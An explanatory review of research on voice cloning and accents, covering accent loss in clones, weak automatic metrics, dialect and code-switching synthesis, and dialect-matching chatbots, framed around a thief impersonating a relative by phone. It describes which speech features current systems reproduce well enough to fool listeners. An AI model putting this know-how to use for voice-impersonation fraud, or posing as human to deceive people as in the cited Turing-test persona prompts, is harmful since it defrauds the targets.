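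Most current systems do zero-shot cloning, which means they can imitate a voice that wasn't in their training data, without retraining. *AccentBox* (Zhong, Richmond and colleagues, 2024) reports that some need only a three-second clip. Suppose a thief has a voicemail in which the nephew from Newcastle says "Sorry I missed you, I'll ring back after work", and wants the same voice to say "I've lost my wallet and I'm stuck in town".

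The software first summarises the voicemail in numbers. In one common design, a speaker encoder turns the recording into a list of numbers. Developers usually borrow the encoder from speaker verification, which checks whether two recordings come from the same person, so it has learned to give similar lists to one person's recordings and different lists to different people's. Newer systems built like language models instead cut the clip into a sequence of short sound codes and continue the sequence, much as a language model continues a text.

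Many systems then convert the thief's sentence into phonemes, using a pronouncing dictionary or a program that predicts pronunciation from spelling. This step doesn't use the voicemail, so *town* gets the same phonemes whether the voice belongs to a Texan or to a Newcastle man who might say something closer to "toon".

The acoustic model then generates the sound of each phoneme using both the clip and what it learned in training. The voicemail contains the vowels of *missed*, *back* and *work*, but not those of *stuck* or *town*. A neighbour could supply the missing vowels because she knows how people who sound like him say those words, but the software can do so only if it has learned from enough speakers like him. Otherwise it uses pronunciations common in its training data, which in most of these systems is largely American English. Developers also tend to train without information about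 accent, so the user may have no setting for correcting the result.

Voice cloning can produce accent hallucination, in which the cloned voice has a different accent from the one in the original recording.

Software also has trouble separating a person's accent from the rest of the voice. Few people can speak consistently in several accents, so the training data almost never contain the same voice in two accents for the software to compare. In *AccentBox*, Zhong and colleagues tested a program adapted from CommonAccent, which identifies accents of English. It chose the right accent out of 13 for 96% of recordings by people it had trained on, but for only 43% of recordings by new people, apparently because it had memorised which person had which accent. After several changes, including a penalty for keeping information about who was speaking, it was right about new people 56% of the time,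 compared with 8% for guessing. Zhong and colleagues then used the improved program to guide a cloning system, in one of several attempts to make software reproduce accents deliberately.

### The accents a system falls back on

Ross and colleagues used ElevenLabs, a commercial system, to generate 30 voices from personality words, with no clip to imitate. Listeners mostly heard 18 of the voices as American and 9 as British, and disagreed about the other three. Few of their answers were accents from anywhere else. Prompts about competence, such as "intelligent", and prompts about friendliness, such as "warm", produced much the same mix of accents.

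These North American listeners could have applied a label like "British" to many accents that people in Britain would tell apart. The experiment also does not show what the system does with a recording of a real person, but it suggests which accents are likely to fill any gaps the recording leaves.

### Foreign accents that fade

For *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer*, Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) recorded 86 people living in the United States who had learned English as a second language. They came from 22 language backgrounds and, on average, rated the strength of their own accents at 3.8 out of 10. Each read a nine-sentence passage. The researchers gave a cloning system a recording of one sentence, had it speak the next, and compared the result with the person's own reading. They tested ElevenLabs V3, a leading commercial system, and two openly available ones, Coqui-XTTS and Chatterbox.

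The raters were 177 Americans who spoke only English. Each session mixed ten real recordings with the ten matching clones, and the raters did not know which were which. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated the clones higher on every quality:

- sounding like a native speaker
- sounding human
- warmth, which rose from 2.4 to 2.8
- authority
- having a "customer service voice"
- whether they would trust instructions or answers from the voice
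- whether they would be comfortable having an intimate conversation with it

The differences held for each of the three systems separately.

The same changes appeared when Zhou and colleagues joined seven sentences into a clip averaging 37 seconds, instead of using one of about five seconds. A 37-second passage contains most of the sounds of English, so sounds missing from the shorter clip can't be the whole explanation. Even when the clip contains a foreign-accented vowel, the systems seem to pull it towards the pronunciations they learned in training. Turning down the expressiveness setting in ElevenLabs did not help either.

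Zhou and colleagues also ran the recordings through CommonAccent. They report on their project page that Coqui-XTTS changed every non-native accent to an American, British, Canadian, Australian or New Zealand one, and that Chatterbox and ElevenLabs each changed 78% of them. These percentages are rough, because the adapted version of CommonAccent in *AccentBox* did poorly with unfamiliar speakers. The direction of the change is more certain, because the human raters heard it too.

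The reason the raters trusted the clones more is less clear. People reading aloud in a second language may hesitate or stress the wrong word, while a clone reads fluently, so the gain could come from fluency as much as from a more familiar accent. The clones also spoke slightly faster, averaging 4.92 seconds per clip compared with 5.11 for the human recordings. Zhou and colleagues suggest that listeners expect a human voice to sound fluent and standard, which would explain how a clone could sound more human than the person it copied. The raters only reported what they thought they would do, and their answers had no consequences.

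Cloning also made the speakers more alike. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on five sentences from each of 43 speakers, then had it identify who was speaking in their other sentences. It was right 85% of the time with real recordings and 53% with clones, and it mistook women for men in 7.4% of cases with real recordings and 17.2% with clones. Some of the drop in accuracy may reflect recording conditions rather than voices. Each person presumably recorded on their own equipment in their own room, which would help a program tell the real recordings apart, and cloning may remove those differences.

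In a further test, the researchers used Chatterbox to clone each voice, then clone the clone, for 50 rounds. The voices drifted in the same direction and their pitch rose steadily. Random errors would have scattered the voices around their starting points, so the system pushes every voice towards a particular way of speaking.

### Scottish and Australian voices, judged locally

American raters can say whether a voice sounds more American, but they are not the best judges of whether a Scottish clone still sounds Scottish. For *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026) recorded a man and a woman from Scotland and another pair from Australia, and recruited listeners from each speaker's region. They kept 47 listeners after excluding those who marked far too much or too little, or who gave the same answer to different questions.

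The listeners heard a real recording of a sentence and then a synthetic version of it. They rated how similar the two were in voice and, separately, in accent, and marked the syllables in the written sentence where the accent differed. Most noticed a difference in the word *futile*, for example, which Scots usually rhyme with *tile* and many Americans rhyme with *brutal*.

F5-TTS and MaskGCT are zero-shot cloning systems, and each was given a clip of the speaker reading a different passage. The third system, SPARC, does voice conversion. It started from a recording of the speaker saying the sentence itself, represented the speech as movements of the mouth and tongue, and rebuilt it from those movements. The table shows average ratings of accent similarity, where higher means more similar.

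| Speaker | F5-TTS clone | MaskGCT clone | Conversion of a real performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish woman | 1.98 | 2.54 | 3.91 |
| Scottish man | 2.06 | 2.48 | 3.57 |
| Australian woman | 3.14 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Australian man | 2.81 | 3.16 | 3.10 |

The Scottish clones scored more than a point below the converted performances, while for the Australians the systems scored about the same. The two cloning systems may have been trained on more Australian or similar speech than Scottish speech, but with only two speakers from each country, the difference could also come from the individual speakers. Both systems date from around 2024, and newer ones may do better with Scottish voices.

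Conversion does not always score highest on these ratings, because listeners find it hard to judge an accent separately from a voice. SPARC badly distorted the Australian woman's voice, and listeners gave the result 1.14 for similarity to her, close to the lowest possible score. They also gave its accent only 2.77, although the accent was her own. Yet when they marked syllables, they found fewer differences in her converted sentences than in either clone. Across all the recordings, voice and accent ratings had a correlation of 0.71, even though listeners were told to judge the two separately. A listener who finds that a clone "doesn't sound like him" may therefore not know whether the voice or the accent is wrong.

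For all four speakers, listeners marked fewer syllables as wrong in converted speech than in clones, but the difference was only a few percentage points. They marked between 16% and 20% of syllables in converted speech and between 18% and 24% in clones. The instructions probably narrowed that gap. They encouraged listeners to mark three to seven syllables in most sentences, and sentences averaged about 21 syllables, so listeners who followed them would have marked at least 14% even of an excellent copy. Listeners from the same region also agreed only modestly about which syllables were wrong.

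Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *It's not a representation of me*, evaluated two commercial services, Speechify and ElevenLabs. According to Ross and colleagues' summary, the services produced American and British accents too often, even when the input specified an African, Indian or Australian one, and users felt frustrated, annoyed and excluded. Zhou and colleagues cite the study as evidence that synthetic voices can exaggerate an accent.

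Voice cloning can exaggerate an accent as well as weaken it, and a drift towards the most common accent does not explain the exaggeration. The system may identify roughly where a speaker comes from and then apply a stereotype of that accent, much as a nurse over-accommodates by using baby talk with every elderly patient. An aunt in Newcastle might find a clone of her nephew with an exaggerated Geordie accent even stranger than one that sounds like a newsreader.

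### Clearer speech that sounds less like the speaker

Some accented speakers might welcome a clone that more people can understand. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, tested whether cloning makes accented Mandarin easier to understand. They took 20 speakers from a collection of heavily accented speech and 20 from a collection of standard Mandarin, gave three commercial systems (ElevenLabs, MiniMax and AnyVoice) about 20 seconds of each voice, and had the systems generate sentences that the speakers had also recorded.

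The analysis included 67 listeners, all native speakers of Mandarin. The researchers excluded anyone from the accented speakers' broad dialect region so that familiarity with the accent would not affect the results. Listeners rated how similar each clone was to the original speaker and how easy each recording was to understand.

Listeners rated accented speakers' clones as less similar to the originals than standard speakers' clones were to theirs. With MiniMax and AnyVoice, the odds of a higher similarity rating were more than three times as great for standard speakers. With ElevenLabs there was no reliable difference, but listeners gave its clones much lower similarity ratings overall, so a gap would have been harder to detect.

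Clones were easier to understand than the original recordings, and the improvement was greater for accented speakers. Standard speech had less room to improve because it was already easier to understand. Still, the two results together suggest that the systems made some of the regional pronunciation more standard, which made the speech clearer and the speaker less recognisable.

Yang and colleagues offer that explanation cautiously, and they did not ask anyone to rate the accents. The two collections also differ in more than accent. The accented one is conversational speech, while the standard one was designed for training text-to-speech software, which needs clean, careful recordings. A cloning system might do better with the second kind whatever the speaker's accent. A cleaner test would use recordings of the same people speaking both ways, as matched-guise studies of attitudes to accents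 do.

### Recognising a copy of oneself

The listeners in these experiments did not know the speakers, so they had only a sentence or two to judge a clone against. People know their own voices much better. In *When Text-to-Speech Speaks in Your Voice* (2026), Ariadna Sanchez and colleagues played people recordings of themselves and synthetic versions of their voices. Zhong and colleagues report that the participants told the two apart with 87% accuracy, mainly by accent and prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. By contrast, listeners judging strangers on standard test recordings may find the best synthetic speech indistinguishable from real speech.

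People may also have used other cues, such as remembering how they had read a particular sentence. But accent and prosody are also the features that clones in the other experiments tended to change. In *VoiceMorph* (2025), participants heard their own voices gradually altered and stopped recognising themselves once the morphing reached about 35%. They too said they relied on prosody.

A speaker's own judgment of a clone doesn't directly tell us what his aunt would notice. She has never studied recordings of him, and on the phone she can't compare the clone with the real voice, but she has heard him talk for years, in many moods. Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, cite evidence that familiarity with a speaker significantly changes how people perceive a clone. They propose testing personal voices on the people who use them, people who know those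 users, and strangers.

Teleki and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who speak through a device because of a disability. Some want the voice they had before an illness, and for them a wrong accent defeats the purpose. Others never had a spoken voice to copy and must choose from the available voices, which in English are mostly American and British. The choice is worse in smaller languages, and one project adapted a Czech voice to speak Lakota, a Native American language. Teleki and colleagues also describe a multilingual user who chose a voice because its rhythm and intonation felt right, even though its pronunciation was less accurate. People can also grow attached to a voice that never suited them after using it for years.

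### Why automatic scores miss the loss

Developers seldom have time to ask a speaker's relatives about every version of their software, so they use automatic measures, usually speaker similarity. A speaker encoder turns the real recording and the clone into two vectors, or lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. This is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1.

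This score can stay high even when the accent changes. Suppose an encoder described a voice with only three numbers, and gave a man 5 for pitch, 5 for huskiness and 1 for how northern his vowels are. A clone with the same pitch and huskiness but southern vowels might get 5, 5 and −1. The products of the matching numbers add up to 25 + 25 − 1 = 49, and the product of the lengths is 51, so the score is 0.96. That is close to the maximum of 1, even though the vowels have changed from northern to southern. Real encoders use many more numbers, without such simple meanings, but they also give little weight to features that did little to tell people apart in training.

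Some cloning systems also use this kind of encoder. If the encoder leaves most of the accent out of its summary, the cloning system never receives the accent, and a similar encoder used for scoring will not detect the loss. Zhou and colleagues found that clones made with Chatterbox's default settings stayed close to the originals by this sort of measure, although listeners thought the clones sounded more native.

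Yang and colleagues compared their listeners' judgments with the results of five speaker-recognition models. All five models placed clones further from the originals for accented speakers than for standard speakers, and the difference was statistically significant in three of them. But recordings of the same person also differ from each other, and they differed more for accented speakers. In one model, the average distance between original and clone was 0.49 for accented speakers and 0.42 for standard ones, while the average distance between two originals by the same person was about 0.42 and 0.34. After subtracting this ordinary variation, the remaining distance was 0.07 or 0.08 in both groups. None of the five models showed a reliable difference between the groups after the subtraction, so none detected what the listeners had heard.

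With the Scottish and Australian voices, Zhong and colleagues tried seven measures, covering speaker identity, accent, pitch and the acoustics of vowels. One speaker-recognition model tended to give better scores to recordings whose accents listeners rated as less accurate (a correlation of −0.32). SPARC may partly explain this, because it kept the speakers' accents while distorting their voices. The most useful measure came from a model trained to recognise accents. Recordings that scored higher on it tended to have fewer syllables marked by listeners (a correlation of 0.46), so it may help developers rank systems roughly. No measure was very good at finding which syllables sounded wrong, with a correlation of 0.22 at best.

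Some automatic measures could reward accent loss. Developers often test synthetic speech by running it through transcription software and counting the errors, on the assumption that clear speech produces fewer. Zhong and colleagues left this measure out of *AccentBox* because transcription software handles some accents worse than others, so a high error count may mean only that the accent is strong. By the same logic, a system could improve its score by giving every speaker a more standard accent. In the same paper, the system that listeners preferred for similarity to the original speaker got a slightly lower automatic score for speaker similarity than its rivals (0.829 against 0.836 and 0.839). Zhong and colleagues suggest that the scoring model may give higher scores to common accents, or that listeners may have been responding to the accent when they thought they were judging the voice.

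The choice of speakers can also hide the problem. *VIPBench* (2026) uses clones of 100 public figures to test when people accept a clone as the person it imitates. All 100 figures speak American English, the accent that systems have learned best, so a good result is weak evidence of how well cloning works for a speaker from Glasgow or Lagos.

### What outsiders count as an improvement

Human ratings share some of these faults when the raters come from outside the speaker's community. The Americans in Zhou and colleagues' experiment did not know whose voices they were hearing or how those people normally spoke. They judged whether a voice was warm, human and trustworthy, and rated the clones higher. A relative of one of the speakers might well have recognized the voice but found the way of speaking unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues' listeners noticed that accented clones were less like the originals,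 but they heard the two together, and might still have missed details that people from the region would catch. In the experiments on fake accents in Britain and Ireland, natives of Dublin and Glasgow were better than outsiders at spotting impostors for the same reason.

No experiment described here directly tested the difference by playing the same clones to insiders and outsiders and comparing their answers, though experiments in which dialect speakers judge synthetic versions of their own dialect come close. Raters often come from wherever recruitment is easiest. According to Zhong and colleagues, the CodecMOS-Accent benchmark used mostly American listeners to rate synthetic speech in many English accents, and nobody had established how well they knew those accents. A company that tunes its system to please such raters would have a reason to remove accents, because doing so would raise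 its scores.

How much a lost accent hinders a thief depends on whom he calls. A bank employee who has never spoken to the customer has no remembered accent to compare the voice with, and may find the smoother clone more convincing than the customer's real voice. The customer's aunt in Newcastle remembers the accent, and the clone's vowels may be her only clue that the call is fake.

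## Systems that speak dialects, mix languages and match the user

The aunt in Newcastle can notice the wrong vowels only because ordinary cloning software lets her nephew's accent drift. Some developers now build systems that speak a chosen dialect on request, and a thief could use one of those instead. To pass as a local through a whole call, he would need, besides the right vowels, to use local words and grammar, know when local people switch languages, and make the small adjustments people make to whoever they are talking to. Software is much better at some of these than at others.

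### Twenty dialects of Chinese

Some of the most detailed ratings of synthetic dialect speech come from China. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that speaks 16 languages and 20 regional varieties of Chinese. In July 2026 it ranked first on a public leaderboard based on blind comparisons between pairs of voices. The system spoke 50 test sentences in each dialect, and three native speakers rated every recording.

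| What the raters judged | Perfect | Mild error | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity (the requested dialect, with no drift towards Mandarin or another dialect) | 66.7% | 31.5% | 1.8% |
| Pronunciation (no missing, swapped or added characters) | 93.5% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Prosody (pace, pauses and intonation like a native speaker's) | 68.1% | 31.9% | 0% |

Raters lowered the pronunciation score when the system dropped, swapped or added a character, so 93.5% means that the system nearly always said the right words. The authenticity score measures whether it sounded like a local, and a third of those ratings recorded a flaw, almost always a mild one.

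If each sentence in a phone call had an independent 66.7% chance of sounding perfectly authentic, a caller would get through five sentences without a flaw about 13% of the time, and ten about 2% of the time. But the flaws probably cluster. Xiang and colleagues give only averages over all 20 dialects, so the system may be nearly perfect in some and poor in others. The raters were also listening for mistakes, which people answering the phone usually aren't, and there are no scores for real speakers to compare with. Being judged acceptable is easier than sounding perfectly authentic. Two native linguists accepted 92.4% of the 500 synthetic dialect recordings they checked for *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a test of speech understanding.

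To keep the system speaking in dialect, Xiang and colleagues rewarded it late in training whenever its output counted as the requested dialect. Rewarding speaker similarity alone would have done little for the dialect, since that score can stay high even after an accent is lost.

### Giving a voice a dialect its owner does not speak

A thief who wants to imitate someone's dialect may have only a clip of them speaking the standard language, or a clone that has lost its accent. Chinese developers work on a similar problem when they clone a voice from a Mandarin recording and use it to generate speech in a dialect.

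In *Task Vector in TTS*, Feng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) started with F5-TTS, one of the cloning systems that did badly with Scottish accents. They trained it further on about ten hours of recordings in one dialect, compared each parameter before and after, and exaggerated the change. For example, if training had moved a parameter from 0.50 to 0.52, they would set it to 0.56, three times as far from its starting value.

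Native speakers of each dialect, or listeners who knew it very well, rated the results for naturalness, including whether the speech matched the requested dialect. On the usual five-point scale, the model averaged 3.18 over eight dialects with the exaggeration and 1.85 without it, compared with 3.69 for real recordings. With the exaggeration, it came close to the real recordings for Shanghainese (3.46 against 3.54) but fell a full point short for the dialect of Hunan (2.23 against 3.25).

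Adding emotion made the task harder. When Feng and colleagues asked for both a dialect and an emotion such as anger or sadness, their best method averaged 2.83 in a separate test. It may therefore be harder to fake a frightened nephew speaking dialect than a calm one. In principle, though, a thief with ten hours of Tyneside recordings could use the same method to restore the vowels missing from a clone.

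He might not need an expensive computer to run it, either. The model in Li, Hu and colleagues' *M5-TTS* (2026) has only 50 million parameters and speaks Cantonese and Sichuanese. On four cores of an ordinary server processor, it produces about one and a half seconds of speech for every second of computing. In Cantonese it got fewer words wrong than a larger system on easy sentences (8.55% against 10.33%), but its clones were less like the original speakers (a similarity score of 0.47 against 0.62). A company that runs such software on its own servers can refuse a suspicious customer, but nobody can do that once the program is on the customer's own machine.

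### Adding a dialect with three hours of recordings

Most dialects have nothing like the thousands of hours of recordings that developers use for Mandarin or English. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DiaMoE-TTS*, tried to get by with very little, in four steps:

1. They began with F5-TTS, which already spoke Mandarin and English.
2. They converted all their text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, which has a symbol for each speech sound, and trained the model on about 700 hours of Mandarin and 400 hours of dialect speech.
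3. They added several small "expert" networks, and a gate that learned to send each sentence to the expert for its dialect. Without this, the dialects tend to blend into an average.
4. For each new dialect, they froze nearly all of the model and trained only some small add-on parts, on about three hours of recordings and copies of them with the pitch and speed changed by up to 15%.

Freezing the model stops it from forgetting the dialects it already speaks. The phonetic alphabet matters because speakers of different dialects read the same Chinese character aloud differently. When Chen and colleagues replaced the phonetic alphabet with pinyin, a spelling system designed for Mandarin, listeners' scores in four dialects fell from 2.2–3.2 to 1.0–1.2.

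With three hours of data, the system could produce speech in the Nanjing dialect, which Chen and colleagues added in the fourth step, but not well enough to fool a local. The dialect scored 1.75, while two styles of Peking Opera recitation with about as much data scored 3.04 and 2.84. The opera recordings were professional, which may have helped, and listeners may be more forgiving of a style that is already artificial. The amount of data does not fully explain the scores, because Shanghainese and the Tianjin dialect scored only 1.80 and 1.66 despite being part of the main training. For the Chengdu dialect, this system scored 2.22 and three established systems averaged 4.05, though one of the three had learned from about three million hours of speech.

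Many varieties have barely reached this stage. For *Saar-Voice*, Oberkircher, Alabi and colleagues (2026) collected six hours of speech in the Saarbrücken dialect of German from nine speakers, as a foundation for future text-to-speech. That is twice as much as Chen and colleagues had for Nanjing. Like most dialects, the Saarbrücken dialect has no agreed spelling for speakers to read from.

Arabic dialects have hundreds of millions of speakers but are still poorly served by speech technology. Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues (2026), in *NADI 2026*, ran an Arabic speech technology competition that for the first time included generating speech in dialect, with sentences from ten countries. One of the 21 teams entered that event. Arabic speakers spell the same dialect word in several ways, often switch to French, English or standard Arabic, and mostly speak standard Arabic in the largest collections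 of transcribed speech. *Habibi* (2026), an open system for Arabic dialects, is an attempt to fill this gap. Its developers paid 10 to 20 native speakers per dialect to rate its accuracy.

Tests that use transcription software make progress harder to see because they can reward a system for losing an accent. The organisers of the Arabic competition set their software to standard Arabic. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026) warns that good speech in the Waziri variety of Pashto could score badly if the software favoured another variety.

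### Local words and well-chosen slang

A text-to-speech system reads out the words it receives. If a thief types "roll", even a perfect Yorkshire voice will say "roll" and not "bread-cake". He has to write in dialect himself or have a language model do it.

The wording of the text also affects how the speech sounds. *SoulX-Podcast* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2025) can turn one Mandarin clip into Sichuanese, Henanese or Cantonese speech in the same voice. Mandarin, Henanese and Sichuanese share a written form, so a sentence in Henanese can look exactly like one in Mandarin. Given such a sentence and a Mandarin voice to copy, the system tended not to keep to the dialect. Xie and colleagues worked around this by putting a short, unmistakably dialectal sentence before the text, and the system continued in that dialect.

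Even so, transcription software got 8% of the characters wrong in the system's Henanese monologues and 28% in its Henanese dialogues, compared with 4% and 15% for Sichuanese. Xie and colleagues had 500 hours of Henanese training data and 2,000 hours of Sichuanese. The transcription software itself probably caused some of the errors.

Typed conversation shows how far word choice can go without an accent. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) analysed 1,023 games in which a person exchanged messages with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the human. The researchers told some models only to convince the other person that they were human. They gave others the same instruction plus the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Adding the persona raised the share of games in which people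 picked GPT-4.5 over the real human from 36% to 73%, and LLaMa-3.1 from 38% to 56%.

Jones and Bergen's earlier prompt, printed in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), allowed the slang words "bet" and "fr" (for real) very occasionally. It banned dated words such as "chilling" and warned against using too much slang, especially at the start of a conversation. Outsiders who learn slang from a list tend to misjudge how much to use and which words are out of date, and the prompt gave the model instructions on both.

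The persona changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from slang. Style, which included things like typing errors, was the most common type of reason the judges gave, at 27%. But they were deciding whether they were talking to a human, and slang that helps a machine seem human does not necessarily make it seem like a member of a particular group.

Sharing a community may help people tell a human from a machine. Without the persona, the two models won about 27% of games judged by students at one university, and 42% to 47% of those judged by people recruited online. The students were choosing between a machine and someone from their own campus, so they may have had more to ask about, although Jones and Bergen had given the models a list of current psychology courses.

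### A foreign phrase in the middle of a sentence

Bilingual speakers switch languages within a sentence, so a system imitating them has to do the same. Current systems often fail because of accent leakage, in which the phrase in the second language takes on the accent of the main one. For instance, when an English sentence about loving "spicy kimchi" ends with those two words in Korean, the Korean comes out sounding English.

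*Phrase-Localized Language-Contrastive Guidance* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to two causes. A cloned voice keeps the habits of the language in the original clip, as cloned voices tend to mix a person's accent with the rest of the voice. The system also usually has one language label for the whole sentence and strengthens that label's effect throughout, including inside the foreign phrase.

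They tested a remedy on OmniVoice, a system that speaks more than 600 languages. OmniVoice builds up a recording in 32 passes, and on each pass it scores the possible sounds for every short slice of time. Call its usual scores S. Lee and colleagues also compute C, the scores when the label names the main language, and P, the scores when the label names the language of the phrase. The new score is

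S + 7m(P − C)

where m is 1 for slices inside the phrase and 0 elsewhere. The difference P − C is whatever makes a sound more Korean than English, say, and the formula adds seven times that difference, but only where the Korean belongs. To find those slices, the method looks at which written characters the model attends to as it produces each one, then widens the region a little on both sides. Missing part of the phrase does more damage than covering too much. The method needs no extra training.

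Lee and colleagues tested it on 1,200 sentences that GPT-5.5 wrote, 100 for each of 12 combinations of English, German, French, Japanese and Korean. They extracted the audio of the foreign phrases and ran it through transcription software that had to detect the language. The table gives the share of phrases that the software transcribed in the right language.

| Main language and phrase | Ordinary OmniVoice | With the new method |
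|---|---|---|
| Japanese phrase in an English sentence | 0% | 58% |
| Korean phrase in an English sentence | 49% | 89% |
| English phrase in a Japanese sentence | 82% | 91% |
| French phrase in a Korean sentence | 2% | 6% |
| All 12 combinations | 23% | 52% |

About half the phrases still came out wrong, as did almost all the French phrases in Korean. MOSS-TTS, which is about ten times the size of OmniVoice and is advertised as supporting code-switching, got only 28% right. On 200 sentences from real Korean–English conversations, the method raised the share of correct phrases from 21% to 36%.

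Native speakers of English then compared pairs of English phrases cut from Japanese and Korean sentences. They judged that the new version sounded more native in 60% of comparisons and the old one in 19%, and could not choose in the rest. Lee and colleagues included only phrases that the transcription software had transcribed correctly, so the listeners did not hear the outright failures.

Sounding native may also be the wrong goal. Lee and colleagues point out that people who mix languages often say the borrowed phrase in the accent of their main language. A Korean office worker who uses the word "deadline" in a Korean sentence probably says it with Korean sounds, and a perfect American "deadline" might strike her colleagues as showing off. The strength of the accent correction is adjustable, so a user could aim for something in between. Since people speak this way too, an accented foreign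 phrase is weak evidence that the speaker is a machine.

The method also does not determine where a sentence changes language. GPT-5.5 chose the switches and put three to five phrases of about six words in each sentence, whereas most switches in real conversation involve a single word. The listening tests covered pronunciation and sound quality, but not whether a bilingual would have switched at those points, which was what mattered in the Nairobi post office.

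### Languages the speaker never learned

Software can also make a cloned voice speak a whole conversation in a language its owner doesn't know. Xiang and colleagues tested this in all 12 directions between Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. The error rate, measured with transcription software, averaged 4.05%, down from 10.09% for the previous generation. It was lowest for Korean voices speaking Chinese (1.09%) and highest for English voices speaking Japanese (6.66%).

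These figures show that the words were right but don't measure the accent. According to Lee and colleagues, a clone tends to keep a foreign accent when the clip and the text are in different languages. This can be an advantage. Politicians have used clones to address voters in languages the politicians don't speak, and those voters would expect a slight foreign accent.

Speaking a community's language used to show that a person had spent years learning it, which is one reason people warm to outsiders who make the effort. A recording or phone call in that person's voice no longer shows this, because a machine can imitate the voice in a language the person never learned. People who know the speaker well have some protection because they know which languages he speaks, but strangers can't make that check.

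### Answering in the caller's dialect

If you ask an openly available spoken chatbot a question in Sichuanese, it usually answers in Mandarin. *DialectS2S* (Shu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents one that replies in the dialect it hears, without being told which to use. In a test with 250 questions, it replied in the same dialect 96% of the time for Sichuanese, 95% for Cantonese and 91% for the Tianjin dialect. Six other systems rarely did so for Sichuanese or the Tianjin dialect, where their best results were 16% and 2%, but two of them did so for Cantonese about half the time.

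The system learned from examples to answer in the user's dialect. Shu and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing Mandarin dialogues into each dialect. A text-to-speech system then spoke the questions in voices copied from 100 short recordings per dialect, and the answers in one consistent voice. This produced about 3,600 question-and-answer pairs in each of the three dialects. In a second stage of training, the system wrote its own answers, another program turned them into dialect speech, and the system learned to produce that speech. Errors in transcripts of its speech fell from about 10% to 7%.

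Machines generated the training speech and judged the system's answers. A program identified the dialect of each answer, and a language model scored the written answers between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5, based partly on how well they followed dialect usage. The system has probably learned any errors in its training speech, and a native listener might hear them.

It might also have trouble with real callers, since the test questions seem to have been synthetic as well. Recognising a dialect is much harder in unfamiliar recordings. In the Arabic competition, the organisers' program identified the speaker's country 81% of the time on recordings like those it had trained on. It was right 29% of the time on newly collected ones, and the best competitor was right 56% of the time.

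Matching a dialect is also cruder than the way people adjust their speech to one another. A Newcastle man talking to his aunt becomes somewhat more Tyneside, and he might become less so if she offended him. DialectS2S picks one of five languages and dialects and replies in it, whoever is calling and however they behave. A fraudster could use the same program to sound local in both Chengdu and Tianjin.

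### Chatbots that use their users' own variety

In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) tested whether people prefer a machine that talks as they do. The participants, all in the United States, were 498 speakers of African American English and 487 users of queer slang. Each watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details in them, such as the colour of a woman's watch. An AI assistant suggested answers in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own variety for the other. Participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

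The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance, as text. They had GPT-4 translate 196 phrases into African American English and showed the results to speakers in groups of five. They kept a phrase only if at least four of the five recognised it as African American English, and stopped when they had ten. The participants therefore saw only translations that had passed this screening.

Speakers of African American English nevertheless had more trust in the assistant that used standard English, were more satisfied with it and found it less frustrating. Each difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also accepted its suggestions slightly more often and clearly preferred it when asked to choose between the two assistants. Users of queer slang trusted both assistants about equally and had no overall preference. They felt that the one that used slang was more like a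 real presence, but they also found it more frustrating.

Their comments help explain this. Some enjoyed the slang, and one liked being called "diva". Others thought it was mockery, or that the assistant used far too much of it, since even people who use such slang don't use it in every sentence. One speaker of African American English wrote that the assistant's version "sounds like a joke and not natural". Another objected to AI using it at all, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black".

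These reactions resemble those to the youngsters Rampton studied, who mostly avoided Creole with black friends because they had no right to it. The participants knew they were dealing with an AI, so its slang could not persuade them that it belonged to their group. In Jones and Bergen's games, the judges did not know which partner was the machine, and a little slang probably helped it. The tasks also differed. Sounding competent helps an assistant in a quiz about video clips, and standard English tends to be the more prestigious variety.

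### Which layers software reproduces

The table sorts the layers of in-group speech by how well current systems reproduce them.

| Layer | Result so far | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds of a widely recorded dialect | Reproduced, with mild flaws | Native speakers' ratings of 20 Chinese dialects |
| Sounds of a dialect with few recordings | Partly reproduced | A score of 1.75 for Nanjing after three hours of data |
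| Dialect in the voice of someone who does not speak it | Partly reproduced | 3.18 against 3.69 for real recordings |
| Slang in typed conversation | Reproduced | GPT-4.5 chosen over a real human in 73% of games |
| Dialect words and grammar | Partly reproduced | Phrases that speakers had screened, and longer answers that only software had judged |
| Pronunciation of a phrase in a second language | Partly reproduced | 52% of phrases recognisable as the right language |
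| Choosing when to switch languages, and with whom | Not shown | Tests covered only the sound |
| Answering in the caller's dialect | Partly reproduced | Over 90% in three Chinese dialects, according to software |
| Shifting by degrees, or away from someone rude | Not shown | Tests covered only matching |

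## How listeners judge synthetic voices in their own dialect

Software can already imitate a widely recorded dialect with only mild flaws. A fraudster using it may go undetected because the person who answers the phone can't hear the flaws, even when she listens closely. She may also never listen for them, because she thinks machines sound American or like newsreaders, and this caller sounds as if he grew up two streets away. Practice might help her hear the flaws, but it would not change her idea of what a machine sounds like.

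### Sensitivity and bias

Psychologists measure a listener's sensitivity and bias with signal detection theory. It assumes that every voice gives the listener some impression of how human it is. Human voices give a stronger impression on average, but voices of both kinds vary, so some AI voices seem more human than some human ones. The listener answers "human" whenever the impression is stronger than some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d' ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that human and AI voices make. Bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off.

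Both are calculated from H, the share of human voices that the listener calls human, and F, the share of AI voices that she calls human.

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

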